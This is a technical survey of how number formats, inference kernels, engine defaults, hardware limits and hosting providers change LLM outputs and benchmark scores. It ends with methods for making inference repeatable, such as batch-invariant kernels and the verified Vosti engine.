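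MXFP4 and NVFP4 can both store only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with either sign, before scaling, but they use different scales. If the largest value in a block is 7.5, the usual MXFP4 rule, described in *MXFP4 for LLM Inference* (Frumkin, Khodamoradi et al., 2026), sets the scale to 1 and cuts 7.5 to 6. NVFP4 can use a scale of 1.25 (with the tensor-wide scale at 1), which restores 7.5 exactly, as 6 × 1.25. The same paper proposes another MXFP4 rule that would choose a scale of 2 and restore the value as 8. This is closer to 7.5, but it doubles the spacing between the values that the rest of the block can take.

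"FP8" by itself is ambiguous. Verma's companion book, *What Broke & Why* (2026), lists four meanings: weights quantised when the engine loads them, quantisation only while a model generates text during training, a quantised KV cache, and kernels that multiply in FP8.

A model that tolerates one kind of quantisation may fail under another. *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs Without FP4 Hardware* (Zhang, 2026) reports that several models of the Qwen2 family break down in vLLM when only the KV cache is in FP8. Keeping the first layer's cache in BF16 repaired all but one, which recovered only partly. With a context of 120,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B scored about 15 points lower with vLLM's default FP8 cache than with a BF16 cache. Storing the cached values in FP8 accounted for only 3 points when Zhang tested it separately, so most of the loss probably came from the rest of the FP8 calculation.

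### Why "INT4" does not name one model

Two people can quantise the same model to INT4 and get different weights, because they may choose different group sizes, leave different layers in 16 bits, or use different methods. GPTQ, a popular method, rounds weights one column at a time and adjusts the remaining columns to compensate for the error so far. It needs *calibration data*, which is sample text used to determine what inputs each layer receives. Kurtić and colleagues found that random tokens were good enough for calibrating an 8-billion-parameter model at 8 bits but reduced accuracy at 4 bits.

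They also compared GPTQ with AWQ, which takes activations into account when quantising weights, by using each to produce a W4A16 version of Llama 3.1 8B. AWQ was 0.2 points ahead on academic benchmarks, but on the programming test HumanEval, GPTQ scored 67.1% and AWQ 63.0%, against 67.3% for the BF16 model. Earlier comparisons had favoured AWQ. The researchers attribute the change partly to better calibration data and a better way of choosing GPTQ's scales.

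Verma found the same unevenness across tasks. An AWQ version of Qwen3-14B scored 0.7 points lower than BF16 on MMLU, 0.6 higher on GSM8K and 3.0 lower on HumanEval, where the drop amounts to five of 164 problems. An AWQ version of Mistral 7B did not score lower than BF16 on any of the three.

In FP4, the choice of method can matter more than the choice of format. Frumkin and colleagues collected these GSM8K scores for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, some from their own tests and some from earlier work:

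| Weights and activations | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| BF16 | 85.4% |
| NVFP4, earlier work | 82.6% |
| NVFP4, own recipe | 82.7% |
| MXFP4, earlier work | 75.7% |
| MXFP4, own recipe | 79.6% |
| MXFP4, own recipe with a tensor-wide scale | 81.9% |
| MXFP4 weights, 6-bit activations | 85.7% |

The three MXFP4 rows span 6.2 points, more than twice the gap between BF16 and NVFP4. All the quantised rows use the best recipes found, so a recipe chosen in advance would probably do worse. The extra scale helped here but lowered average accuracy in a wider test on other benchmarks. *Unveiling the Potential of Quantization with MXFP4* (2026) cut the average gap between MXFP4 and NVFP4 from 10% to under 1% by changing only how MXFP4 handles scales.

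### INT8 kernels that disagree

Reduction order does not affect the result of adding integers, because no rounding is involved, as long as the total fits in the available bits. *The Integer Alibi* (Chen, 2026) checked this condition for INT8. The largest product in the models tested is 128 × 127 = 16,256, and a 32-bit integer can hold the sum of 132,104 such products. The longest sum in these models has 12,288 products, so it fits.

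Chen then ran a W8A8 version of Qwen3-1.7B in vLLM on one RTX 4090 and changed only the INT8 matrix-multiplication kernel, using either one from NVIDIA's CUTLASS library or one written in Triton. Each kernel reproduced its own output exactly after a restart on all eight prompts, but none of 64 generated texts matched between the two kernels.

The integer sum is exact, but kernels can produce different results when they convert it back to floating point. The kernel multiplies the sum by the activation scale and the weight scale, then rounds the result to BF16. One kernel can compute (sum × activation scale) × weight scale, and another sum × (activation scale × weight scale). These are floating-point multiplications, so the two versions can round differently.

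To test this explanation, Chen first gave both kernels identical inputs. Their outputs differed in 188 of the 196 layers, but only for about five numbers in a million, and never by more than one BF16 step. Chen then set the scales to powers of two. Multiplying by a power of two changes only the exponent and needs no rounding, so the kernels should agree. They agreed in all 196 layers and in all 252 layers of an 8-billion-parameter model. When Chen rounded every weight scale in the complete models to a power of two, the two kernels also generated identical text for all 8 prompts on the smaller model and all 16 on the larger. This is strong evidence for the explanation. Chen did not test whether changing the scales hurts accuracy.

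These tiny differences still changed the top token at 4.7% of positions when both kernels read the same text. At that rate, a 64-token reply would have at least one changed top token about 95% of the time (1 − 0.953⁶⁴). Chen tested one GPU and one model family, and measured agreement between the kernels rather than benchmark accuracy.

FP8 kernels do not compute exact sums. When Chen compared two of them on random matrices, the share of outputs that differed grew from 8% for sums of 512 terms to 53% for sums of 32,768 terms. Over the same range, the INT8 kernels differed on at most eight outputs in a million. INT8 therefore removes one source of variation from matrix multiplication, but attention and other operations still use floating point.

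A quick check can miss these differences. In *Spec Sheets Are Not Kernels* (Chen, 2026), three INT8 kernels produced identical text on a single fixed prompt with a different small model.

### Llama 3.1 at three sizes

The broadest evidence on accuracy comes from Kurtić and colleagues (2025), who ran more than 500,000 evaluations of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The table gives average scores on two collections of benchmarks. Scores on the harder collection are rescaled so that random guessing earns zero.

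| Model | Benchmarks | BF16 | FP8 (W8A8) | INT8 (W8A8) | INT4 (W4A16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | standard | 74.06 | 73.55 | 74.29 | 73.11 |
| 70B | standard | 84.40 | 84.16 | 84.29 | 84.00 |
| 405B | standard | 86.79 | 86.89 | 86.20 | 86.78 |
| 8B | harder | 27.6 | 27.9 | 28.0 | 26.5 |
| 70B | harder | 41.7 | 41.7 | 40.5 | 40.6 |
| 405B | harder | 48.7 | 48.7 | 47.9 | 48.2 |

FP8 scored within about half a point of BF16 in every comparison. INT4 scored about a point lower than BF16 on both test collections at 8B and on the harder collection at 70B. INT8 appears to do worse than FP8 for the larger models on the harder tests, which is consistent with the study's claim that activations are harder to quantise than weights. Some activations are up to 100 times larger than average, and because integer codes are evenly spaced, covering these outliers leaves few codes for the other activations.

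Some of these differences are noise. The 8B model scored 2.0 points higher on GSM8K in INT8 (84.8%) than in BF16 (82.8%), and lower precision is unlikely to have made it better at arithmetic. A single half-point loss is therefore also weak evidence that quantisation made a model worse.

Scores also depend on how the quantisation is tuned. An earlier study found that the 405B model scored 10 points lower in INT8 than in FP8 on the harder collection. Kurtić and colleagues reduced the gap to 0.7 points with more careful quantisation, so the earlier result overstated the accuracy lost to INT8 itself.

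### Reasoning models

Kurtić and colleagues also tested six reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family, sampling 20 answers per question. These are their average accuracies on AIME 2024, the 30-problem contest:

| Model | BF16 | FP8 | INT8 | INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 30.1 | 29.8 | 26.7 | 24.6 |
| Qwen 7B | 53.2 | 53.2 | 55.2 | 50.9 |
| Llama 8B | 49.3 | 50.8 | 49.1 | 46.3 |
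| Qwen 14B | 66.7 | 68.1 | 66.3 | 66.0 |
| Qwen 32B | 69.8 | 68.5 | 68.2 | 68.8 |
| Llama 70B | 67.8 | 69.2 | 67.8 | 65.6 |

In FP8, three models scored higher than in BF16, two scored lower and one stayed the same, which is what noise would produce. In INT4, all six scored lower, by 0.7 to 5.5 points. Noise alone would lower all six only one time in 64, so INT4 probably causes a small real loss on this test, largest for the smallest model. On the easier MATH500 benchmark, the 1.5B model lost 2.2 points in INT4 and the other five changed by no more than 0.4.

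*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports a similar result from a more recent comparison of FP8 and BF16 versions of one model on 32 benchmarks. The FP8 version scored higher on 17 and lower on 15, and averaged 0.06 points higher overall. Only three differences exceeded 2 points, all on benchmarks with at most 541 questions. The comparison leaves out one instruction-following test, on which both versions often returned empty answers.

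A single run is a poor basis for claims about how 4-bit quantisation affects reasoning. *What Broke & Why* withdraws an earlier claim that a 32-billion-parameter model scored 6.7 points higher on AIME 2024 in BF16 than in NF4, another 4-bit format. That gap came from one seed. Over four seeds, the NF4 version averaged 52.5% and the BF16 version 50.0%, which was not a significant difference.

### FP4 results from 2026

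FP4 results often come from quantising activations as well as weights to 4 bits, so they are not directly comparable with the W4A16 results above. Small models can lose several points. Verma compared BF16 and NVFP4 versions of Llama 3.1 8B on 200 items per task with five seeds. GSM8K accuracy fell by 3.8 points, from 85.8% to 82.0%, and MMLU accuracy fell by 1.3 points, from 57.7% to 56.4%. The reported uncertainty was at most 1.7 points for each GSM8K score and up to 2.6 for each MMLU score, so only the GSM8K loss clearly exceeds the uncertainty.

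Frumkin and colleagues found a similar NVFP4 loss of 2.7 points on GSM8K. Their best MXFP4 result without the extra scale was 5.8 points below BF16, and raising only the activations to 6 bits removed that loss. The 4-bit activations therefore seem to have caused most of the loss for this model and test. Across their wider set of models and benchmarks, more precise weights also helped.

Developers of larger models report smaller losses, but they often keep sensitive parts in higher precision. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an NVFP4 version of a mixture-of-experts model in which only the experts use 4-bit weights and activations, while attention and the final projection stay in BF16. The developers tried four recipes, which scored between 89.3% and 91.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and between 97.1% and 98.0% on AIME 2026. The recipe whose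 token probabilities were closest to the BF16 model's had the lowest GPQA score, which suggests that differences this small are weak evidence of which recipe is best.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports results for NVFP4 models on 35 benchmarks. Median recovery, a variant's accuracy divided by that of its reference run, was 99.52% with an FP8 KV cache and 99.36% with an NVFP4 cache. The reference run had BF16 weights but used an FP8 cache, so these figures don't include any loss from moving the cache from 16 to 8 bits.

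### When the format depends on the GPU

GPUs differ in the formats they can multiply directly:

| NVIDIA GPU | INT8 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | yes | no | no |
| H200 | yes | yes | no |
| B200 | yes | yes | yes |
| B300 | yes, at about 1/30 of FP8 speed | yes | yes |

If a GPU lacks support for a format, the engine may silently convert the numbers to FP16 or FP32 (Singh, Pflueger and colleagues, 2026, *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack*). The weights keep their 4-bit values, but the arithmetic is more precise than the label suggests. If the engine also leaves the activations in 16 bits, the model computes a different function from the one it computes on a GPU with FP4 circuits, and it may score higher on the older GPU.

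Support also depends on the engine. Chen's August 2026 audit of the B300 found that vLLM had no ready-made INT8 kernel for it, so an INT8 W8A8 model would load but fail at its first forward pass. Users could switch to a Triton kernel for INT8, but vLLM's FP8 path for the same style of scaling had no Triton option. INT8 and FP8 scores from a B300 would therefore differ in kernel as well as format. Comparing INT8 on an A100 with FP8 on an H200 also changes the GPU.

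Zhang found that on H100 and H200 GPUs, vLLM uses a fast kernel for an FP8 KV cache only if it can reach an NVIDIA server over the network. Otherwise, it switches to another kernel without an error message, so Zhang logged which kernel each run used.

### Models released in 4 bits

Some developers release a model in 4 bits from the start. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, for example, use MXFP4 as their native format. The public may then have no 16-bit original, in which case nobody outside the company can measure how much accuracy the model lost through quantisation.

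Converting an MXFP4 model to BF16 keeps the same weights and does not recover a higher-precision original. Each MXFP4 weight is one of a few simple numbers times a power of two, such as 1.5 × 2⁻³ = 0.1875, and BF16 can store almost any such value exactly. If the converted model scores differently from the native version, the cause is the activations, the kernels or some other part of the configuration.

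A 4-bit version can also differ from the BF16 model in more than rounding. The Nemotron developers trained some of their 4-bit versions further to match the BF16 model's outputs, a technique called quantisation-aware distillation. Comparing such a version with the BF16 model measures the combined effect of the format and the extra training.

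## Software and resource settings that pass for numerical noise

Two runs with the same weights, GPU and number format can differ for reasons other than rounding. An inference engine may add a token to the prompt, apply a different rule for choosing tokens, or stop a reply early. The text then diverges and the score changes, much as they would after a rounding difference. But an evaluator can usually find and remove these causes, and some of them change scores far more than rounding does.

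### Five engines and a reference

In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) compared five engines (vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama) with a reference, Hugging Face's transformers library. They ran five models of 4 to 30 billion parameters on GSM8K, GPQA Diamond, LiveCodeBench and SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions. Every run used greedy decoding in FP16, one request at a time, on a single H100. They formatted the prompts themselves to keep the formatting the same across engines, and averaged the results over 12 seeds per setting.

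The table gives the gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores, in points.

| Model | GPQA | GSM8K | SimpleQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 4.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 | 10.2 | 0.8 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 30B | 5.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 8.6 | 16.6 | 1.0 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | 3.5 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 5.7 |

The two largest gaps are on GSM8K, and Ollama had the lowest score in each. The DeepSeek model scored 78.5% in transformers and 61.9% in Ollama, and its final answer differed on 27% of the questions. Rounding is unlikely to explain this gap, because its effects should largely cancel on a benchmark this large, as they did for the three Qwen3 models. The gap was also about the same on a different GPU, an NVIDIA L40 (78.0% in transformers and 61.7% in Ollama).

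### An extra start token and a repetition penalty

Pape and colleagues traced the largest gaps to two defaults in Ollama. One adds a beginning-of-sequence token to the start of the prompt, even when the user tells Ollama to leave the prompt unchanged. The templates of the Llama and DeepSeek models already include this token, so the prompt starts with two. LMDeploy also duplicated the token with the DeepSeek model.

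Ollama also applies a *repetition penalty* of 1.1, which makes the model less likely to reuse recent tokens. In the usual formula, the engine divides a recent token's logit by the penalty if the logit is positive and multiplies it by the penalty if it is negative. Suppose the model has written that the baker has 3 × 6 = 18 rolls and is about to write "The answer is 18". If the token for 18 has a logit of 22 and an unused token for 16 has a logit of 20.5, the penalty lowers 22 to 20 and the model writes 16. The penalty changes the gap between the two logits by 2, whereas 99.9% of the BF16 gap changes that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured were no larger than 0.375. Setting the temperature to zero does not prevent this, because the engine applies the penalty before it picks the highest logit.

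The researchers removed one default at a time and measured GSM8K accuracy again:

| Setup | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| transformers (reference) | 84.23% | 78.47% |
| Ollama, default settings | 74.30% | 61.87% |
| Ollama, extra start token removed | 82.64% | 69.22% |
| Ollama, repetition penalty removed | 75.97% | 73.54% |
| LMDeploy, default settings | 84.53% | 73.54% |
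| LMDeploy, extra start token removed | not applicable | 78.24% |

Removing the penalty raised the DeepSeek model's score by 11.67 points. The gains from the two Ollama changes add up to 10.0 points for Llama, almost exactly its gap to the reference. They add up to 19.0 points for the DeepSeek model, more than its 16.6-point gap, so the two effects probably overlap.

Once LMDeploy's extra token is removed, transformers and the four engines other than Ollama all score between 78.24% and 78.47% with the DeepSeek model, a difference of three questions. Arithmetic differences between these five programs therefore had very little effect on the average, and most of the 16.6-point spread probably came from the two defaults.

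Neither default affected the accuracy of Qwen3 4B. Its template has no start token, and removing the penalty left its scores unchanged. Testing one model is therefore not enough to show that an engine's defaults are harmless. Pape and colleagues found in a survey that many papers don't name the engine, so readers often can't check whether its defaults affected a published score.

### Caching, CUDA graphs and tied logits

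In the same study, the researchers also changed three settings that affect only the arithmetic or the handling of ties. They switched off prefix caching, which can regroup the terms of a sum, and CUDA graphs, which record a series of GPU operations and replay it to save time. They also patched LMDeploy's rule for tied logits to match PyTorch, which picks the tied token with the lowest ID. LMDeploy normally uses a parallel search whose result depends on timing.

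| Change | GSM8K, points | GPQA, points |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix caching off | −1.1 to +0.5 | −1.0 to +3.5 |
| CUDA graphs off | 0 to +0.2 | −1.5 to +1.5 |
| LMDeploy ties broken as in PyTorch | −0.5 to +0.1 | −3.5 to 0 |

GPQA has 198 questions, so 3.5 points is a net change of seven answers. None of the three changes consistently raised or lowered scores, as one would expect from rounding and near-ties. By contrast, removing the start token or the penalty never lowered a score.

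Small effects can still change a ranking. On GPQA, Qwen3 4B beat the DeepSeek model by 2.5 points in transformers but lost to it by 0.5 points (one question) in LMDeploy. Qwen3 4B was ahead by 2.5 points again with the patched tie-breaking rule.

Another study found larger differences between settings within a single engine. *Attention to Detail* (Zine, Coignion and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in vLLM on A100 GPUs with three attention kernels, and with prefix caching and chunked prefill on or off, repeating each combination 30 times. On 30 questions about long documents, Qwen3-4B scored between 0.37 and 0.43 with the FlashInfer kernel and between 0.20 and 0.35 with two versions of FlashAttention. Prefix caching changed accuracy significantly in six of ten combinations of model and benchmark, raising it in some and lowering it in others. Chunked prefill had a significant effect in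 only one, probably because most prompts were too short to trigger it.

The kernels should differ only in rounding, but FlashInfer's advantage is suspiciously large and consistent. On programming problems, it also scored higher than the older FlashAttention version with all five models. The runs used a temperature of 0.4, so random sampling may explain part of the difference. Zine and colleagues say that separating noise from a real effect would require fixed seeds and a token-by-token comparison of logits. Until then, these results are better treated as a reason to check the kernels than as a measurement of rounding.

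### Prompts that change with the date or the machine

A prompt can change even if nobody edits it. The chat template for Llama 3.2 normally writes the current date into the system prompt, the instructions that the model reads before the question. Cooper and colleagues ran their GPU comparison over two calendar days, so some runs received different text. Up to 37.6% of outputs differed between GPUs in tests that would otherwise have shown no differences.

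The date also made runs with different seeds disagree on the same GPU. It affected Cooper and colleagues' fixed-order kernels as well as ordinary ones, so someone who didn't know about the date could have concluded that the fixed-order kernels had failed. They solved the problem by using a fixed date in all their reported runs. The Qwen and DeepSeek models they used were unaffected because those templates contain no date.

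Programs that run a model as a coding agent can add more hidden text. Microsoft (2026) describes one that puts the working directory and operating system into the system prompt. Error messages may also expose the agent to file paths. Moving a coding-agent test to another server can therefore change the prompt as well as the hardware.

### Memory limits and time-outs

Hardware can also affect a score by limiting how much a model can write. Llama 3.1 8B's KV cache takes up 131,072 bytes per token in a 16-bit format, so a reply of 32,768 tokens needs about 4.3 gigabytes. The weights take up another 16 gigabytes, which leaves room for only one such reply at a time on a 24-gigabyte GPU. An evaluator may set a lower length limit on this GPU to run several requests together. Any reply that reaches the limit before giving its final answer then counts as wrong, and the model appears worse at mathematics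 on the smaller GPU.

A time limit has a similar effect on slow setups. On their H100, Pape and colleagues found that Qwen3 Thinking 30B generated about 152 tokens per second in SGLang and 13 in transformers. At those speeds, a reply of 32,768 tokens takes under 4 minutes in SGLang and about 43 minutes in transformers. With a 10-minute limit, generation in transformers would stop after about 7,700 tokens.

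### Containers in agent benchmarks

In agent benchmarks, the model runs programs inside a *container*, an isolated environment with its own share of memory and processor time. The container's limits can change the score even if the model runs on the same GPU. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested this by running the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents, under six resource settings. These ranged from the benchmark's recommended resources as a strict limit to no limit.

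Under the strict limit, infrastructure errors stopped 5.8% of tasks, often because the system killed a container that had briefly used too much memory. The error rate fell to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources and to 0.5% with no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than under the strict limit.

Most of that gain came from agents using methods that had been impossible with less memory, rather than from fewer crashes. Between the strict limit and three times the resources, the success rate changed by no more than noise, since most of the agents that crashed would have failed anyway. Above three times, it rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6. In one task, some models began by installing a large set of data-science packages, which used up all the memory under tight limits, while others wrote the mathematics from scratch and needed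 much less. A more generous limit can therefore make the benchmark easier for some models than for others.

Resource limits had less effect on SWE-bench, where agents fix bugs in existing software. Across 227 problems with ten attempts each, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. A single run would not reveal a difference that small. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) found that single-run scores on a version of SWE-bench varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run, with standard deviations above 1.5 points even at temperature zero.

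Anthropic also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, possibly because servers respond more slowly when they are busy, but did not measure this effect. It recommends being sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the resource settings are known to match.

### The same model from different hosts

Many evaluators run a model through a hosting company and can see little of how it is configured. In August 2025, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 32 times on the AIME 2025 mathematics contest at each of several hosts. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports that the hosts' median scores ranged from 36.7% to 93.3%.

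The lowest score came from CompactifAI, which sells compressed versions of models, so the company had probably changed the model itself. Microsoft's Azure scored 80.0% because it ran an old version of vLLM that ignored the requested reasoning effort and ran every request at medium instead of high. After Microsoft fixed this, Azure's median rose to 93.3%, matching the best hosts.

Epoch AI, a research group, later compared hosts on GPQA Diamond using several open models. It found a range of faults:

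- Some hosts rejected requests because too many had arrived.
- Others returned empty or unfinished replies, sometimes because their real length limit was lower than the advertised one.
- A few replies ran past the 10-minute time limit.
- Amazon's service did not receive the correct reasoning effort for gpt-oss from OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to hosts, so all three effort levels performed the same.

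When Epoch AI compared hosts, it retried failed requests up to three times and marked those that still failed as wrong. Its scores therefore reflect a host's reliability as well as the quality of its answers. Hosts also did noticeably worse with GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, than with the more established Qwen3.

Using OpenRouter, which routes requests to different hosts, can make even a simple classification task unrepeatable. In *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026) asked eight models to classify the ideology of sentences from British party manifestos, 100 times per sentence at temperature zero. Between 26% and 92% of sentences got the same label every time, depending on the model. For five of the eight models, most of the variance arose within individual hosts rather than from switching between them. The same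 task was perfectly repeatable on the researchers' own hardware.

Some developers now publish tests for hosts. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* (2026) explains that many reports of low scores for the company's models came from wrong decoding settings. Kimi's test suite therefore checks the settings first and runs benchmarks only if they pass. According to EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)*, this first check sends requests with forbidden values for temperature and other settings, which a correctly configured host should reject. The benchmarks include AIME 2025, whose long answers can expose KV-cache bugs and quantisation losses that short tests miss. The full suite takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

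Kimi's own service requires a temperature of 1 in thinking mode, which rules out greedy decoding. Evaluators can therefore compare hosts only by averaging many sampled answers.

### An order of diagnosis

The first thing to check is whether the model ran at all. *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) found that Ollama refused every request that offered tools to Phi-3 or Gemma-3. The study's evaluation program saved each refusal as an ordinary reply that called no tool, so a simple analysis would have given both models a score of 0%. llama.cpp accepted the request with the same weights. When the researchers described the tools in the prompt instead, Phi-3 made valid calls in 38% of its turns on average.

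If all the requests ran, four comparisons separate most of the remaining causes:

1. *Input token IDs.* Compare the IDs that the engine actually processed, since it may add tokens after the evaluation program has saved the prompt. If only the number of input tokens is available, an extra start token still raises it by one. A changed date may not affect the count.
2. *Decoding settings.* Compare the values in force, including defaults that nobody set, such as penalties, length limits and reasoning effort. If changing a setting has no effect on the output, the engine may be ignoring it.
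3. *Stop reasons and output lengths.* Engines usually record whether a reply ended naturally or reached a limit. One unusually short or long reply means little, because a single token flip can cause it. A shift in the average is better evidence. On GPQA, the DeepSeek model's replies were over 9,000 tokens shorter on average in Ollama than in transformers.
4. *Logits at the first differing token.* Up to this point both runs have read the same text, so their logits are directly comparable. In Cooper and colleagues' comparison of GPUs, the median margin at this token was 0.125 in BF16 and less than 0.0001 in FP32.

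The logits come last because a small margin does not prove that rounding caused the change. A different date in the prompt would also tend to flip the closest decisions first. Once the inputs and settings match, the size of the change in the logit gap helps identify the cause. If a token leads its rival by 0.125 in one BF16 run and trails it by 0.125 in the other, the gap has moved by 0.25, which rounding can easily explain. If the token leads by 3 in one run and trails by 1 in the other, the gap has moved by 4, far more than the rounding differences measured in BF16. A change that large points to different weights, a quantised KV cache or a bug in the engine.

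## Making inference repeatable

If two runs use the same weights, prompts and settings, only the arithmetic can make their outputs differ. Engineers can fix the order of addition, fix the shape of every batch, or use enough precision that the order rarely matters. They can also let the arithmetic vary and correct the tokens afterwards. Each method protects against only some configuration changes, so the choice depends on what will differ between the runs.

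### Batch-invariant kernels

A batch-invariant kernel groups each sum the same way at every batch size. To add *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, for example, it might always compute (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*).

*CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains why this reduces speed. If the kernel always splits its sums, a large batch spends time on an unnecessary extra step to combine the subtotals. If the kernel never splits them, a small batch leaves most of the GPU idle.

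vLLM has a batch-invariant mode and SGLang a deterministic mode, both built on such kernels. Their measured costs vary widely:

- *LLM-42* found that SGLang's mode lowered throughput by 24% to 36% for Llama 3.1 8B on H100 GPUs, depending on the lengths of the prompts and replies.
- Qi and colleagues found that vLLM's mode more than doubled the running time of two Qwen3 models in batches of four.
- Zhao and colleagues found that vLLM's mode cut throughput by up to 74% on much larger models.

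The modes also slow down every request on the server. In *LLM-42*'s test, 11 ordinary requests together produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 needed a deterministic answer, all of them had to use the slower kernels, and the total fell to 415.

Better kernels can recover some of the speed lost by making inference repeatable. According to Qin and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4 has two attention kernels for decoding, one for a fully occupied GPU and one for a partly idle GPU. Both add numbers in the same order, so the engine can switch between them without changing the result.

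### Tests of the vLLM and SGLang modes

In September 2026, Qin and colleagues put these two modes, in vLLM 0.28.0 and SGLang 0.5.19, through the same four tests as the engines' default modes. The table shows how many pairs of logit vectors matched to the last bit. FA3 (FlashAttention 3) and Triton are two sets of attention kernels.

| Model | Mode and attention kernel | Batch | Chunk size | Prefill or decode | Cached prefix |
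|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | vLLM, FA3 | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | vLLM, Triton | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SGLang, FA3 | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SGLang, Triton | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 3 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | vLLM, FA3 | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |
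| Gemma 3 4B | vLLM, Triton | 242 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 192 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | SGLang, FA3 | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 10 of 14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | SGLang, Triton | 256 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 3 of 384 | 9 of 14 |

vLLM's mode passed every test on Llama, and so did SGLang's with FA3. On Gemma, both engines' modes failed in all four categories, whichever attention kernel they used.

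Part of the explanation is that some of Gemma's layers attend only to a window of recent tokens. In both engines, FA3 uses a batch-wide limit on sequence length to determine whether to mask older tokens, and the outcome also changes how it divides up the work. A long request can therefore change the arithmetic for a short one in the same batch. SGLang's Triton kernels use different algorithms for prefill and decode, so the results of the two rarely agree, even on Llama. These explanations cover only some of the mismatches.

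Many of the mismatches would not change a token, and the researchers don't call them bugs. Whether a mismatch matters depends on the run. For example, a difference between prefill and decode can affect a benchmark only if the engine runs out of memory halfway through a reply, discards the KV cache, and later rebuilds it by prefill.

### Vosti's definition and proof

Qin and colleagues also built an engine, Vosti, and proved that it is deterministic under their definition, which was outlined earlier in words and can be stated exactly. Let *W* be the fixed model, number formats and platform. Each time a request receives an output, the engine records (*ℓ*, *y*), where *ℓ* is the exact bits of the logits and *y* is the token. A request's *view* is its own records in order. It excludes any information about other requests or about steps at which the request received no output.

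An engine is deterministic if the following holds for any two executions under *W*, and any two requests *r*₁ and *r*₂ in them with the same prompt and initial sampler state:

view(*r*₁) is a prefix of view(*r*₂), or view(*r*₂) is a prefix of view(*r*₁).

The definition uses prefixes because one execution may stop earlier than the other. If one request has received 9 tokens and the other 12, the first 9 records must match bit for bit.

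The proof is by induction on the tokens. Two requests with the same prompt start with the same history. At each step, Vosti's logits equal those from reprocessing the whole history with an empty cache, so equal histories give equal logits. Equal logits and sampler states give the same next token, so the histories stay equal.

Most of the work lies in proving the claim about the logits, in two parts:

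- *The engine*: Verus, a tool for verifying programs written in Rust, checks that every stored key and value equals what a fresh calculation would give. This must remain true while requests share, discard and rebuild parts of the cache. The engine has about 14,000 lines of code and 65,000 lines of proof.
- *The kernels*: a second program checks that each token goes through the same operations in the same order, whatever the batch size, chunk size or memory layout.

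Among other things, the proof assumes that the compiler, the GPU and the translation between the two parts are correct. It also assumes that the attention values are finite, which the engine doesn't check as it runs. Vosti runs on a single GPU and does not support mixture-of-experts models. The proof does not guarantee the same bits with another GPU model, compiler version or number format.

Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven Llama and Gemma models. On an H200, it decoded 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but its prefill was slower than both vLLM's and SGLang's. It was also slower than SGLang's deterministic mode in a simulated workload of long coding-agent sessions.

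### Full FP32 and LayerCast

With FP32, the order of addition can still vary, but the resulting differences are much smaller. According to Yuan and colleagues, FP32 takes about twice as much memory and time as BF16. The weights of an 8-billion-parameter model, for example, grow from 16 to 32 gigabytes.

The LayerCast method stores the weights of the linear layers (the large matrix multiplications) in BF16 and converts them to FP32 one matrix at a time, just before each is used. It used 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of outputs diverged across configurations.

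LayerCast is slower than BF16, however. Chu and colleagues measured latency 133% to 374% higher, depending on the model, on an NVIDIA A6000 with batches of eight. Cooper and colleagues explain that decode speed depends mainly on how quickly the GPU can read the weights. LayerCast writes an FP32 copy of each weight matrix to GPU memory and then reads that copy, which is twice the size of the original.

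According to Cooper and colleagues, making rounding errors ten times smaller makes flips about ten times rarer, but no level of precision eliminates them. With LayerCast, some outputs still differed between types of GPU in 5 of their 12 combinations of language model and benchmark.

### The same order on different GPUs

ReproFuse is the set of fixed-order FP32 kernels that Cooper and colleagues used in their comparison of GPUs. It follows four rules:

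1. *Standard arithmetic only.* The kernels use ordinary FP32 circuits instead of tensor cores.
2. *No autotuning.* The shape of the matrices alone determines the kernel settings, so every GPU uses the same ones.
3. *A fixed split.* The length of a sum determines how many parts the kernel divides it into, and the kernel always adds the subtotals in the same order.
4. *No dependence on the batch.* A request gets the same result at any batch size up to 64.

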